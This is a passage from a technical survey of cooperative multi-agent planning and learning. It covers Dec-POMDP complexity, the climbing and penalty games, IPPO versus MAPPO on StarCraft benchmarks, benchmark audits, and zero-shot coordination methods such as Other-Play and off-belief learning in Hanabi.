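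The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It starts with the problem of deciding whether a huge square grid can be covered with tiles when only certain tiles may sit side by side or one above the other. This problem is NEXP-complete, and the proof turns it into a task for two agents. Each agent learns one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one valid tiling, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same position or incompatible tiles for neighbouring ones.

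Each agent sees only its own position, so its answer must work for any position its partner might see. An agent that saw both positions could easily name two tiles that fit. To never lose a point, both agents must answer from the same complete, valid tiling, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the puzzle. The task description is also much smaller than the grid. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid has over a million positions, yet the agents can learn their two positions in 40 steps, one binary digit at a time.

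Bernstein and colleagues prove the same hardness result for three or more agents whose combined observations always reveal the exact state, so the problem is hard even when nothing is hidden from the team as a whole. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* points out that the problem is undecidable if the task has no time limit, meaning that no algorithm can find the best joint policy in every case.

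### Settling for a good plan

These results concern finding the best joint policy in the worst case. Accepting a slightly worse policy does not remove the worst-case difficulty, because finding one within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-hard, but it can still work well in particular cases. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, consider only policies that depend on an agent's last few observations, and discard unpromising partial policies as they search. They also calculate an upper bound on the value of any joint policy by assuming that the agents learn the true state from time to time. On a benchmark in which agents push boxes, with horizons of up to 100, their policies come within 1% of this bound, and so within 1% of the best policy.

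Some tasks are easier because of their structure. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its own observations, and the agents' observations together reveal the state. Such a problem is still hard to solve, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

Interchangeable agents also make planning easier, because the planner can ignore which agent does what. If 8 of 12 such agents do one thing and 4 do another, there are 495 ways to assign the actions, all with the same effect. Karabulut and Braun therefore count how many agents follow each policy. With the horizon and everything else fixed, the work grows as a power of the number of agents instead of exponentially, but the power can be large. In a two-step task with the tiger problem's actions and observations, each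 agent has 27 policies, so 100 interchangeable agents would have about 10¹⁴³ joint policies. Counting reduces these to about 10²⁷, still far too many to compare one by one.

Many tasks that researchers describe as Dec-POMDPs may not need such elaborate policies. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks and found that only 43% of the scenarios required memory for high scores. In the rest, agents that reacted only to their current observation did as well as agents that remembered earlier ones. Without memory, there are far fewer policies for a planner to consider. In the tiger problem, an agent that reacts only to the latest sound has at most 27 fixed rules to choose from, whatever the horizon.

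### What messages change

Much of the computation in planning goes into preparing agents to act on different information. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to the model and prove that when messages are free, instant and reliable, agents can do no better than to tell each other everything they observe. They argue that an agent that has heard everything can work out what it would have known under any other rule for sending messages, and act as it would have then.

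If all the agents share all their observations, they have the same information at every step, so the planner can treat the team as one agent that receives all the observations and chooses the joint action. The problem is then a POMDP, which lowers its complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If the combined observations reveal the state, the complexity drops to P.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages may cost something | Free messages |
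|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, their observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When sending messages reduces the team's reward, planning is in general at least as hard as it is without communication, because the penalty may be so large that no message is worth sending. The planner also has to decide when each agent should send a message, which depends on what its teammates are likely to know already. In the two-step tiger problem, sharing what each agent heard raises the team's total reward by about 14.8, so it is worth doing only if the penalty is smaller than that.

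The top row of the table supports the advocates of shared perception. When every agent sees the full state, messages change nothing and planning takes comparatively little computation. But the agents still have to break ties in the same way, and the work is polynomial in the number of states, which can itself be very large. The column for free messages assumes that a message always arrives and that everyone knows this, so it doesn't apply to the generals, whose messenger may not arrive, even if sending him is free.

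Pynadath and Tambe also used the model to examine STEAM, whose helicopter pilots make one quick comparison to decide whether to communicate. To decide exactly whether announcing that a goal has been achieved is worthwhile, an agent would have to add up the consequences over every possible sequence of states and observations, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the horizon. But the quick comparison tended to make STEAM send unnecessary messages across a significant range of conditions.

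*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) presents a method for agents that can share only some of their data. The agents all compute the same sequence of joint actions despite their different beliefs, and they estimate how much the team is losing because its data are incomplete. A designer can have the agents send a message when the estimated loss is large.

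### Improving one agent at a time

Agents can avoid planning for the team if each keeps improving its own action while the others keep theirs fixed. In 1996, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described potential games, a class of games in which this process must end. A potential game has a single function Φ of all the agents' actions, and whenever one agent alone changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does.

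To prove this, suppose the agents change their actions one at a time, each only when the change raises its own payoff. Every change then raises Φ, so the agents can never return to a combination of actions they have left. If there are finitely many agents and actions, there are finitely many combinations, so the changes must stop. When they do, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

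Any team with a shared reward is playing a potential game, with the reward itself as Φ. So are drivers who choose between roads on which the delay depends only on how many of them there are, though each driver cares only about their own journey. (Rodriguez's proof that agents editing a shared document eventually settle is of the same kind.)

The agents have to take turns making changes, because if two corridor robots at the same end switch ends at the same moment, they will still be together. Each agent must also be able to tell whether a change would help, which is difficult if it can't see what the others are doing.

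The same argument applies when agents improve whole policies instead of single actions. In the three-step tiger problem, two agents that always listen earn −6. If only A switches to listening twice and then opening the opposite door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times, the average rises to about −0.3. If B then adopts A's rule, it rises to about 5.2, the highest value any joint policy can reach in three steps.

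As a shortcut, planners can improve one agent's policy at a time. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a method that finds the best policy for one agent while the others' policies stay fixed, which makes each search a single-agent problem, then moves to the next agent until nothing improves. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) uses a version of this method for large problems in which actions have predictable effects, because the number of joint histories grows exponentially even in those problems. Similarly, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) presents a method that seeks a locally optimal joint policy in polynomial time instead of the best one.

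But the equilibrium that the agents reach can be far from the best. Suppose two robots can either carry a heavy crate, which takes both of them, or collect small boxes. The team earns:

| | B goes to the crate | B collects boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the crate** | 100 | 1 |
| **A collects boxes** | 1 | 2 |

If both are collecting boxes, they earn 2. A robot that goes to the crate alone reduces this to 1, so neither goes. They would stay with the boxes even if the crate were worth a million, so an equilibrium can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best reward. If one robot starts at the crate and the other among the boxes, the result depends on which of them moves next. (Researchers have tested learning agents on a harsher version, the climbing game, which penalises failed attempts at the best joint action.)

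Both robots in this example can see everything, but that doesn't help them while each considers only its own next change. A could go to the crate and accept a lower reward until B joins it, but then A would be reasoning about the pair. A joint planner would find the crate at once by comparing all four combinations of actions. The computation needed for that comparison grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 9.8 million joint actions, compared with 40 ways for one agent to change its action.

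### Paying to coordinate at the right moments

A team may be able to plan some steps jointly and others separately. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (Probine, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice, treating coordination as something that uses resources. The options range from optimising all decisions together to having each agent optimise its own decisions while taking the other's as given, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. Both agents know the shared cost function, so each is uncertain only about what the other will do. The problems are differentiable, meaning that the cost varies smoothly with the agents' decisions, as when robots choose how far to move.

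In the simplest example, two robots on a line start at 0 and move to positions *x* and *y*. They try to minimize ½(*x*² + *y*²) + exp(−((*x* − *y*)/1.5)²), where the first term is the energy they use and the second is a penalty for being close together. If both stay at 0, the total is 1. If one robot moves 0.5 by itself, the total rises to 1.02, so neither has a reason to move alone. If they move 0.5 in opposite directions, the total falls to 0.89. The lowest possible total is 0.886, when each has moved about 0.57.

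At the point where both robots stay put, the cost surface is level in every direction, so its slope can't reveal that a better solution exists. Its curvature can. The second derivatives of the cost form a small table, the Hessian:

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| ***x*** | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| ***y*** | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The two entries of 0.11 give the curvature when one robot moves alone, and because they are positive, the cost rises. The entries of 0.89 describe how one robot's move changes the effect of the other's. When the robots move in opposite directions, the curvature is 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78, and the cost falls. Probine and colleagues use this second-order test. Where the slope is zero, a solution is a local Nash equilibrium if the curvature is positive for each agent's own moves, and it is jointly optimal, at least among nearby solutions, if the curvature is positive in every direction.

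The robots' bad equilibrium is much less stable than the one with the crate. Suppose B starts slightly off the equilibrium, at 0.01, and the robots take turns choosing their best reply to each other's position. A moves to about −0.08, B replies with 0.35, and A replies with −0.56, which brings them close to the best solution. In this case, the robots can escape the bad equilibrium just by watching each other, provided that they can revise their choices before acting on them.

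When decisions extend over several steps, the team has to choose when to coordinate. Coordinating at a few steps may not be enough, because some improvements require joint changes at many steps at once. In one of the paper's examples, the curvature for a joint change spread evenly over *k* steps is proportional to 5 − 2*k*, which is positive for one or two steps but negative for three. A team that checked every pair of steps would find nothing to improve, although changing all three together would lower the cost.

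Probine and colleagues then let the two robots move repeatedly along the line, and searched for solutions from many random starting points. They assumed that the team was equally likely to reach any solution compatible with the steps at which it coordinated, and that coordinating for longer carried a larger penalty. With 6 steps, some uncoordinated robots swapped places needlessly. Coordinating at steps 4 and 5 was enough to prevent this, so the best strategy favoured short intervals containing those two steps. With 10 steps, there were more kinds of inefficient uncoordinated behaviour, including robots swapping places twice, and the team did best by coordinating from step 3 to step 8, despite the larger penalty.

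The longer horizon therefore made a joint plan worth computing for six steps out of ten instead of two out of six. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that every solution is equally likely. Robots that could keep replying to each other before committing might seldom swap places twice, and would then have less reason to compute a joint plan.

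## Experiments with agents trained together

The two robots on the line could calculate the penalty for any pair of positions before they moved. Learning agents start without that knowledge. They try actions and come to prefer those that have earned high rewards. Researchers have trained teams this way since the early 1990s, and much of their work concerns how much the agents need to know about one another while they learn.

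### Learning alone

In independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a simple case in which two agents repeatedly choose actions and receive the same reward. Each agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of what each of its own actions earns. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it replaces *Q*(*a*) with

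*Q*(*a*) + *λ*(*r* − *Q*(*a*)),

where the learning rate *λ* lies between 0 and 1. With *λ* at 0.1, a reward of 10 raises an estimate of 4 to 4.6. The agent explores at first by choosing almost at random, then increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

This is enough to solve the corridor problem. Suppose the robots each earn a reward of 10 if they separate and nothing if they don't. While both choose at random, each robot earns 5 on average at either end. Sooner or later, chance makes A's estimate for north slightly higher, so A goes north more often. Going south then earns B more on average, and each robot's preference strengthens the other's. Claus and Boutilier tested a game with this structure and found that pairs of independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two solutions in about half the trials.

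The experiments also tested "joint action learners", which see what their partner does and keep an estimate for every combination of actions. The extra information helped only a little. A joint action learner still has to pick its own action, so it averages its estimates over what its partner usually does and ends up with roughly the same numbers as an independent learner.

Both kinds of learner have difficulty because their partner is learning too. An estimate that was accurate earlier may now be wrong because the partner's behavior has changed. A single agent that tries every action often enough and slowly reduces its learning rate will eventually learn what each action is worth, but this guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same. An independent learner also can't tell whether a bad reward came from its own action, bad luck or its partner trying something out.

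*Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin et al., 2025) shows that independent learners can approach the best joint policy to within a fixed error, which arises from the agents' dependence on one another. When each agent's results depend heavily on what the others do, independent learners can fall far short of that policy.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's best-known example is a game in which agent A has three actions, *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and agent B has *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂. Both agents receive the same reward, shown in the table. The last column and row show each action's average reward with a partner that chooses at random.

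| | *b*₀ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*₀** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| ***a*₁** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| ***a*₂** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Average for B** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best combination is *a*₀ with *b*₀, which earns 11. But while B explores, A receives −30 for *a*₀ as often as it receives 11, so the average payoff for *a*₀ is negative. Only *a*₂ has a positive average for A, and only *b*₂ does for B, so the learners first settle on that combination, which earns 5.

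They don't stay there, because as long as A keeps choosing *a*₂, B can earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to *b*₁. Once B has switched, A can earn 7 instead of 6 by switching to *a*₁. Claus and Boutilier's agents took this path, which ends at *a*₁ and *b*₁. From there, if A tries *a*₀ alone or B tries *b*₀ alone, they earn −30. If B is choosing between *b*₀ and *b*₁, *a*₀ is A's best choice only when B chooses *b*₀ more than three-quarters of the time.

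Even these small improvements are slow, because an agent gains by switching only once its partner has almost stopped exploring. Suppose A chooses *a*₂ most of the time and each of its other actions with probability *e*. Then B's average payoff is 6 − 35*e* from *b*₁ and 5 − 10*e* from *b*₂, so B gains by switching to *b*₁ only if *e* is below 4%. A later gains by switching to *a*₁ only if B chooses each of its other actions less than 2.7% of the time. Agents that explore less also take longer to notice that another action has become better.

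Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds of learner will settle on an equilibrium if their exploration decreases in the right way, but not necessarily on the best one. This failure is usually called relative overgeneralisation. The learner judges each action by its average result over everything the partner does, so it chooses a mediocre action over one that is excellent with the right partner.

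Joint action learners can address this problem because they estimate that *a*₀ and *b*₀ earn 11 together. Claus and Boutilier made such agents more optimistic by having them judge each action by the most it could earn if the partner chose the matching one. They tested this on the penalty game, in which two combinations earn 10, a safe one earns 2 and a mismatch between the two best incurs a penalty. Agents that relied only on optimism did badly because they couldn't tell which of the two best combinations to aim for. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match them reached one of the best combinations every time.

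These games remain difficult for newer methods. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran nine algorithms on the climbing game for 25 rounds at a time, where perfect play earns 275. Their averages ranged from 170 to 195, and six of them averaged 175, the total for choosing *a*₁ and *b*₁ every round. In the penalty game, all nine earned the full 10 a round when there was no penalty, but only about 2 a round when the penalty was 25 or more. The reason is again that, against a random partner, the safe action earns more on average than either of the others once the penalty exceeds 8.

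Optimism still helps in more recent work. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a method that gives less weight to worse-than-expected results, since a partner's exploration may have caused them, and reports the maximum score of 275 on the climbing game. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test because many algorithms get stuck at the safer combination of actions.

### Training with team-wide information

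Agents can learn together even if they will later act on their own. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that training often takes place in a laboratory or a simulator, where agents can have access to each other's observations and to facts that none of them will see later. In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents learn with access to this team-wide information, but each acts only on its own observations.

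One way to train agents together is with a centralised critic. Many learning agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm of this type, limits how far one batch of experience can change the actor. Typically, once an action's probability has moved by 20%, the same batch no longer pushes it further in that direction.

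In independent PPO (IPPO), each critic receives only its own agent's observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic receives the state of the whole environment or all the agents' observations together. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers a shelf late because another robot, out of its sight, was blocking the aisle. A critic with information about both robots can predict the delay, so training doesn't penalize the delivery robot's last turn for it. The agents don't need the critic after training. In the climbing game, the MAPPO critic gets no useful extra information, because the situation is the same in every round and only the partner's choice varies.

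Another way is value decomposition, which *QMIX* (2018) places between independent learning and fully centralised learning. Each agent *i* has a network that estimates the value *Q*ᵢ of its own actions. During training, a mixing network combines these into an estimate for the team,

*Q*_tot = *f*(*Q*₁, …, *Q*ₙ; *s*),

where *s* is the full state. The function *f* can take many forms, but *Q*_tot may never fall when one of the *Q*ᵢ rises. If each agent then picks the action with its own highest value, the team automatically gets the combination with the highest *Q*_tot. This avoids a search over all the joint actions.

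*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some problems don't allow a decomposition with this restriction, and the climbing game is one of them. If *Q*_tot always rises with A's estimates, A must rank its actions in the same order whatever B does. But *a*₀ is A's best action against *b*₀ and its worst against *b*₁, so no *Q*_tot with this restriction can reproduce the table.

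### Independent learners in StarCraft

By 2020, most new methods for cooperative teams estimated some kind of joint value, and researchers usually tested them on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In its battles, each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a certain radius, and the team fights units controlled by the game's built-in program.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried IPPO on 16 of these maps and found that it often matched or beat the centralised methods. It outperformed QMIX on three of the hardest maps. It won 80% of its battles on one of these and 60% on another, compared with 0% and 9% in the results then available for MAPPO. When they gave IPPO's critics the full state, it performed substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. Removing PPO's limit on changes to the actor also ruined the results, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. They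 suggest that the limit keeps each agent from overreacting while its teammates are changing.

IPPO had not overcome relative overgeneralisation. In a separate test that penalised failed cooperation, it had the same problem as many other methods. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concluded that the StarCraft maps do not pose this problem, possibly because a battle unfolds over many steps. A difficult choice that two agents would have to make simultaneously can become a series of easier ones, in which each agent responds to what the other has just done. This favours the view that agents who see each other act can do without a joint plan, but only in tasks that give them time to respond.

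Other studies from the same period cast some doubt on IPPO's lead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO competed with other leading methods on four benchmarks with little tuning, so some of IPPO's success may have come from PPO rather than from independent learning. Papoudakis and colleagues found that MAPPO did much better than IPPO on two of five StarCraft maps and about the same on the others. In a simulated warehouse where each robot saw only the nine cells around it, four robots earned an average return of 49 with MAPPO and 32 with IPPO. With only two robots, which rarely got stuck in the narrow passages, the two methods scored almost the same. Independent learning was competitive on most tasks where every agent could see everything.

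IPPO's agents shared network weights, so they were not fully independent either. Each agent learned from the whole team's experience, and all of them used the same network throughout training.

*SMACv2* (2022) introduced a redesigned version of the StarCraft challenge. Tessera and colleagues recount that its developers had found that agents could solve many of the original maps while ignoring their observations, so a team could win by repeating a learned series of moves. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) found that many methods with leading results on StarCraft and simulated football could do worse than standard methods on tasks without an opposing team.

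Some researchers still hold that local information is not enough. In *SACHI*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) give the example of two delivery drones approaching the same rooftop, where each drone's best action depends on what the other is about to do. In their method, each agent's network receives information from its teammates before the agent chooses an action. The method matched or beat the best of twelve others on each of five tasks. This is evidence for sharing information while agents act, though each agent still chooses for itself.

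### An audit of the benchmarks

If agents can win while ignoring what they see, a high score does not reveal how they coordinate. Tessera and colleagues therefore looked beyond scores at how the agents in their 37 scenarios behaved. They used IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, trained every combination ten times, and did not let agents share network weights. They then applied six diagnostics:

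- whether agents with memory earn more than agents that react only to their current observation;
- how much an agent's history helps to predict its action, beyond its current observation;
- how well its current observation alone predicts its action;
- whether what one agent has seen and done helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond everything the teammate itself has seen and done;
- whether two agents' actions at the same moment are linked more closely than their current observations explain (synchronous coupling);
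- whether one agent's past helps to predict what another does next, beyond the other's own past (influence over time).

Every measure except the comparison of earnings shows how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. These measures can be above zero by chance, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and measured again. They counted a link only if it was stronger in the real data than it was on average in the shuffled data.

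Agents' actions were related to their histories in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised scores in only 43% of them. Much of what the agents tracked was apparently useless to them. A teammate's information helped predict actions in 70% of the scenarios. Synchronous coupling appeared in 65% of scenarios and influence over time in 81%. Ten had influence over time without synchronous coupling.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Synchronous coupling | Influence over time |
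|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments (simple movement and signalling) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style battles, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (agents control parts of one simulated body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
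| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

In both versions of Overcooked, agents cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. They relied more on fixed habits and less on responding to one another when they could all see the same things. In the first version, every agent sees the whole kitchen. Synchronous coupling appeared in all five layouts but influence over time in only two, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to rigid habits about who stands where. The second version hides some information from each agent. Influence over time then appeared in every layout, and a teammate's information helped to predict actions in 82% of layouts, compared with 20% in the first version.

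The particle environments gave a similar result across three tasks. In one, a speaker that knows the goal can guide a listener only through a narrow message channel. The speaker's past influenced its partner more strongly than any agent's past did in the other two tasks. In another, agents must spread out to cover different landmarks without messages, much like the corridor robots, and each agent's actions depended most heavily on what its teammates had privately seen and done. In the third, each agent could learn its goal at every step through a wide channel, and the agents mostly just reacted.

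The audit also gives a newer comparison of IPPO with MAPPO, in which the median difference in score favoured MAPPO in 29 of 32 scenarios, although many of the differences were small. Training with team-wide information therefore usually helped a little when each agent had its own network, and the StarCraft results of 2020 look more like an exception.

Tessera and colleagues stress that their diagnostics describe the agents they trained, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might behave differently in the same scenario. In Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards but their own, so memory ought to be valuable, yet these algorithms did not use it. The measures are biased in small samples, and they detect statistical links, not causes. The counts of coordination may also be too high, because one agent under one training method was enough for a scenario to count, and a measure of pure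 noise would exceed its shuffled average about half the time.

### Crowded grids

Most of these scenarios involve small teams. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how Q-learners behave as their environment gets larger and more crowded. The agents move on a square grid with sides of 8 to 32 cells and occupy between 3% and 50% of it. A run counts as a success only if every agent reaches a single shared goal. Each agent receives a reward of −0.005 per step and 1 for reaching the goal.

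On small, sparsely filled grids, the agents learned to coordinate and stayed coordinated. As training went on with 16 agents on a 16 by 16 grid, their arrival times grew closer and more of them reached the goal together. With 18 agents on a 24 by 24 grid, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered. When there were 144 agents on the same grid, they jammed and few reached the goal.

Yamaguchi attributes the wavering to what the paper calls kernel drift. As an agent's teammates learn, the same action leads to different results, so the agent's estimates keep going out of date. In the middle region, the agents synchronise for a while, then their own learning disrupts the synchrony. In the most crowded grids the drift weakens, but the updates to the network become erratic and coordination doesn't recover.

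Each agent's input includes a number that identifies it. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers, the success rate no longer varied with density, and the coordinated region disappeared. The identical robots in the corridor had the same problem, since nothing made them act differently from one another.

The map is a weaker guide to independent learning than the paper's title suggests. All the agents share one network and one store of past experience, so each agent also learns from the others' experience. Yamaguchi also drew the line between regions at the 60th percentile of the study's own results, so "coordinated" partly means "better than most of the other grids tried". The study had no planner for comparison, so the jams don't show how much a joint plan would have helped 144 agents trying to reach one place.

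### Whether training is a joint plan made in advance

An advocate of planning can object that all of these teams acquired a joint plan before they were tested. Like a Dec-POMDP solver, training searches for a joint policy with a high expected reward and gives each agent its part. The clearest case is the StarCraft agents that win without observing the battle, because a fixed series of moves for every unit is a joint plan in the ordinary sense. *QMIX*'s longer version, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), suggests viewing the mixing network as "a manager that coordinates learning".

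Training also resembles planning because most of the computation happens before the agents start work. Papoudakis and colleagues used almost 139,000 hours of processor time for their comparison, not counting the search for good settings. Tessera and colleagues trained their Hanabi agents for ten billion steps. The finished agents act quickly and need no messages because this training has already fitted them to each other.

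Nobody specified the joint plan, and no agent represents it. In the climbing game, an independent learner stores three numbers, one for each of its own actions. It has no record of what its partner does, and may not even represent that it has a partner.

Both points are true, but they also apply to many planned teams. A programmer who runs a solver doesn't know in advance what joint policy it will produce, and a robot can carry out its part of that policy without representing the rest. A better way to tell planning from learning is to ask whether anything compared combinations of the agents' actions. A planner that compared the nine combinations in the climbing game would choose the one worth 11. Independent learners end up with 7 because nothing makes that comparison. By this standard, independent learning is not joint planning, even when it produces a joint policy as good as a planner's.

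Centralised training is harder to classify. MAPPO's critic uses information about the whole team, but each agent's actor still changes according to how well its own actions turned out. QMIX estimates the value of combinations of actions, but only in a form that lets each agent choose separately. In both cases, engineers also gave the agents a common reward and trained them together, often with a single shared network.

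The experiments therefore show that agents can coordinate without planning jointly while they act, and in some tasks without anything that plans for them during training. They do not show how much this depends on having practised with the same partners. Tessera and colleagues note that agents that train together tend to develop arbitrary conventions that break down with unfamiliar partners. Even the corridor robots would have this problem, because half of the trained pairs send A north and half send A south. If A from one pair worked with B from another, they would separate only half the time, no more often than if each chose a direction at random.

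## Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Swapping partners between trained pairs of corridor robots is a small version of a standard test that compares agents' scores with the partners they trained with (self-play) to their scores with partners from separate training runs (cross-play). The runs use the same task and learning algorithm, and usually differ only in their random starting points. Agents should still coordinate after the swap if they respond to what both can see, but may not if they rely on a private convention.

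Researchers use cross-play as a convenient test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to coordinate well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. Cross-play can overstate this ability, because two runs of one algorithm may settle on the same arbitrary convention. It can also understate it, because agents can fail in cross-play for reasons unrelated to conventions.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a choice between levers. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers, and they earn 1 if they pick the same one and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so the strangers have no focal point and match one time in ten.

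Now suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and earn 1 every time. If such an agent meets one from another run, they match with probability 1/9, so they earn about 0.11 on average. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9, about eight times as much. Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

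An agent doesn't have to be sure that its partner will see this. Suppose the partner picks the 0.9 lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. The 0.9 lever is then worth 0.9*p*, and each of the others is worth (1 − *p*)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice once *p* exceeds 11%. If the partner picks at random among all ten, *p* is 10%, and the 0.9 lever is slightly worse than the others.

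Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to this choice. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing that matters. Any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In each training game, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling, and the agents otherwise learn as usual. If both agents always pull "lever 3", they usually pull different levers and earn only 0.11 on average. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so both agents learn to pull it. In the experiment, they earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers, while ordinary self-play agents earned 1 in training and failed with strangers.

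Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play and nothing in the game has a label, the other designer can do no better than to use it too. The designers never discuss the task, but they still need a more general agreement to use the same learning method, one that covers games neither has seen.

### Hanabi

The main test for these methods was Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Partners build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, for at most 25 points. A hint identifies every card in a partner's hand that has a given colour or number. The team has only eight hint tokens, which it can slowly earn back, so good partners make a hint mean more than its literal content. If both understand that they hint only at cards that are ready to play, "this is green" also means "play this".

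In 2020, the leading learning method for Hanabi was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Its agents averaged almost 24 points with their training partners and 2.5 with partners from other training runs. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play by shuffling the colours separately for each agent. They also tested an extra training task in which agents learn to predict which of their own cards they can safely play or discard.

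| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods scored almost the same in self-play. In cross-play, the prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so shuffling the colours accounts for only part of the improvement. Network size also mattered. With Other-Play, the simplest networks from different runs cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while more complex networks differed in more ways.

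Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an agent trained by the combined method and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. On the same deck, the Other-Play agent's team scored higher 15 times out of 20 and tied twice.

Other-Play gives up the extra 0.1 in the lever game, and it works only if the designer knows the symmetries in advance. It also blocks only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One of the Other-Play agents used the convention "any colour hint means play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this convention, because it treats every colour alike.

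Agents from separate Other-Play runs scored 21.77 with each other, largely because the runs tended to settle on similar conventions based on number hints. In a later test with an agent that preferred colour hints, they scored 4.05.

### Off-belief learning

That test comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), in which Hu, Lerer and colleagues looked for a method that would need no list of symmetries. Their simplest example has two players, Alice and Bob, separated by a wall. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no penalty either way. She can instead remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5.

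Self-play agents learn a code for the light and earn 10 with their training partners. "On" means cat in about half the runs and dog in the rest, so agents paired across runs earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise.

In off-belief learning, an agent makes different assumptions about the past and the future. It interprets everything its partner has done as if the partner had acted at random, but it plans on the assumption that both will play well from now on. In the example, this works as follows:

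1. Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so he learns nothing. A guess is worth 0 on average, and he stops for 0.5.
2. If the wall is gone, Bob sees the animal. This is a fact whatever Alice's reasons were, so he guesses correctly and earns 10.
3. Alice can predict both responses. Using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the wall.

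An agent that learned the best response to a random partner would miss this solution. A random Bob would ignore what he saw, so Alice would end the game for a payoff of 1.

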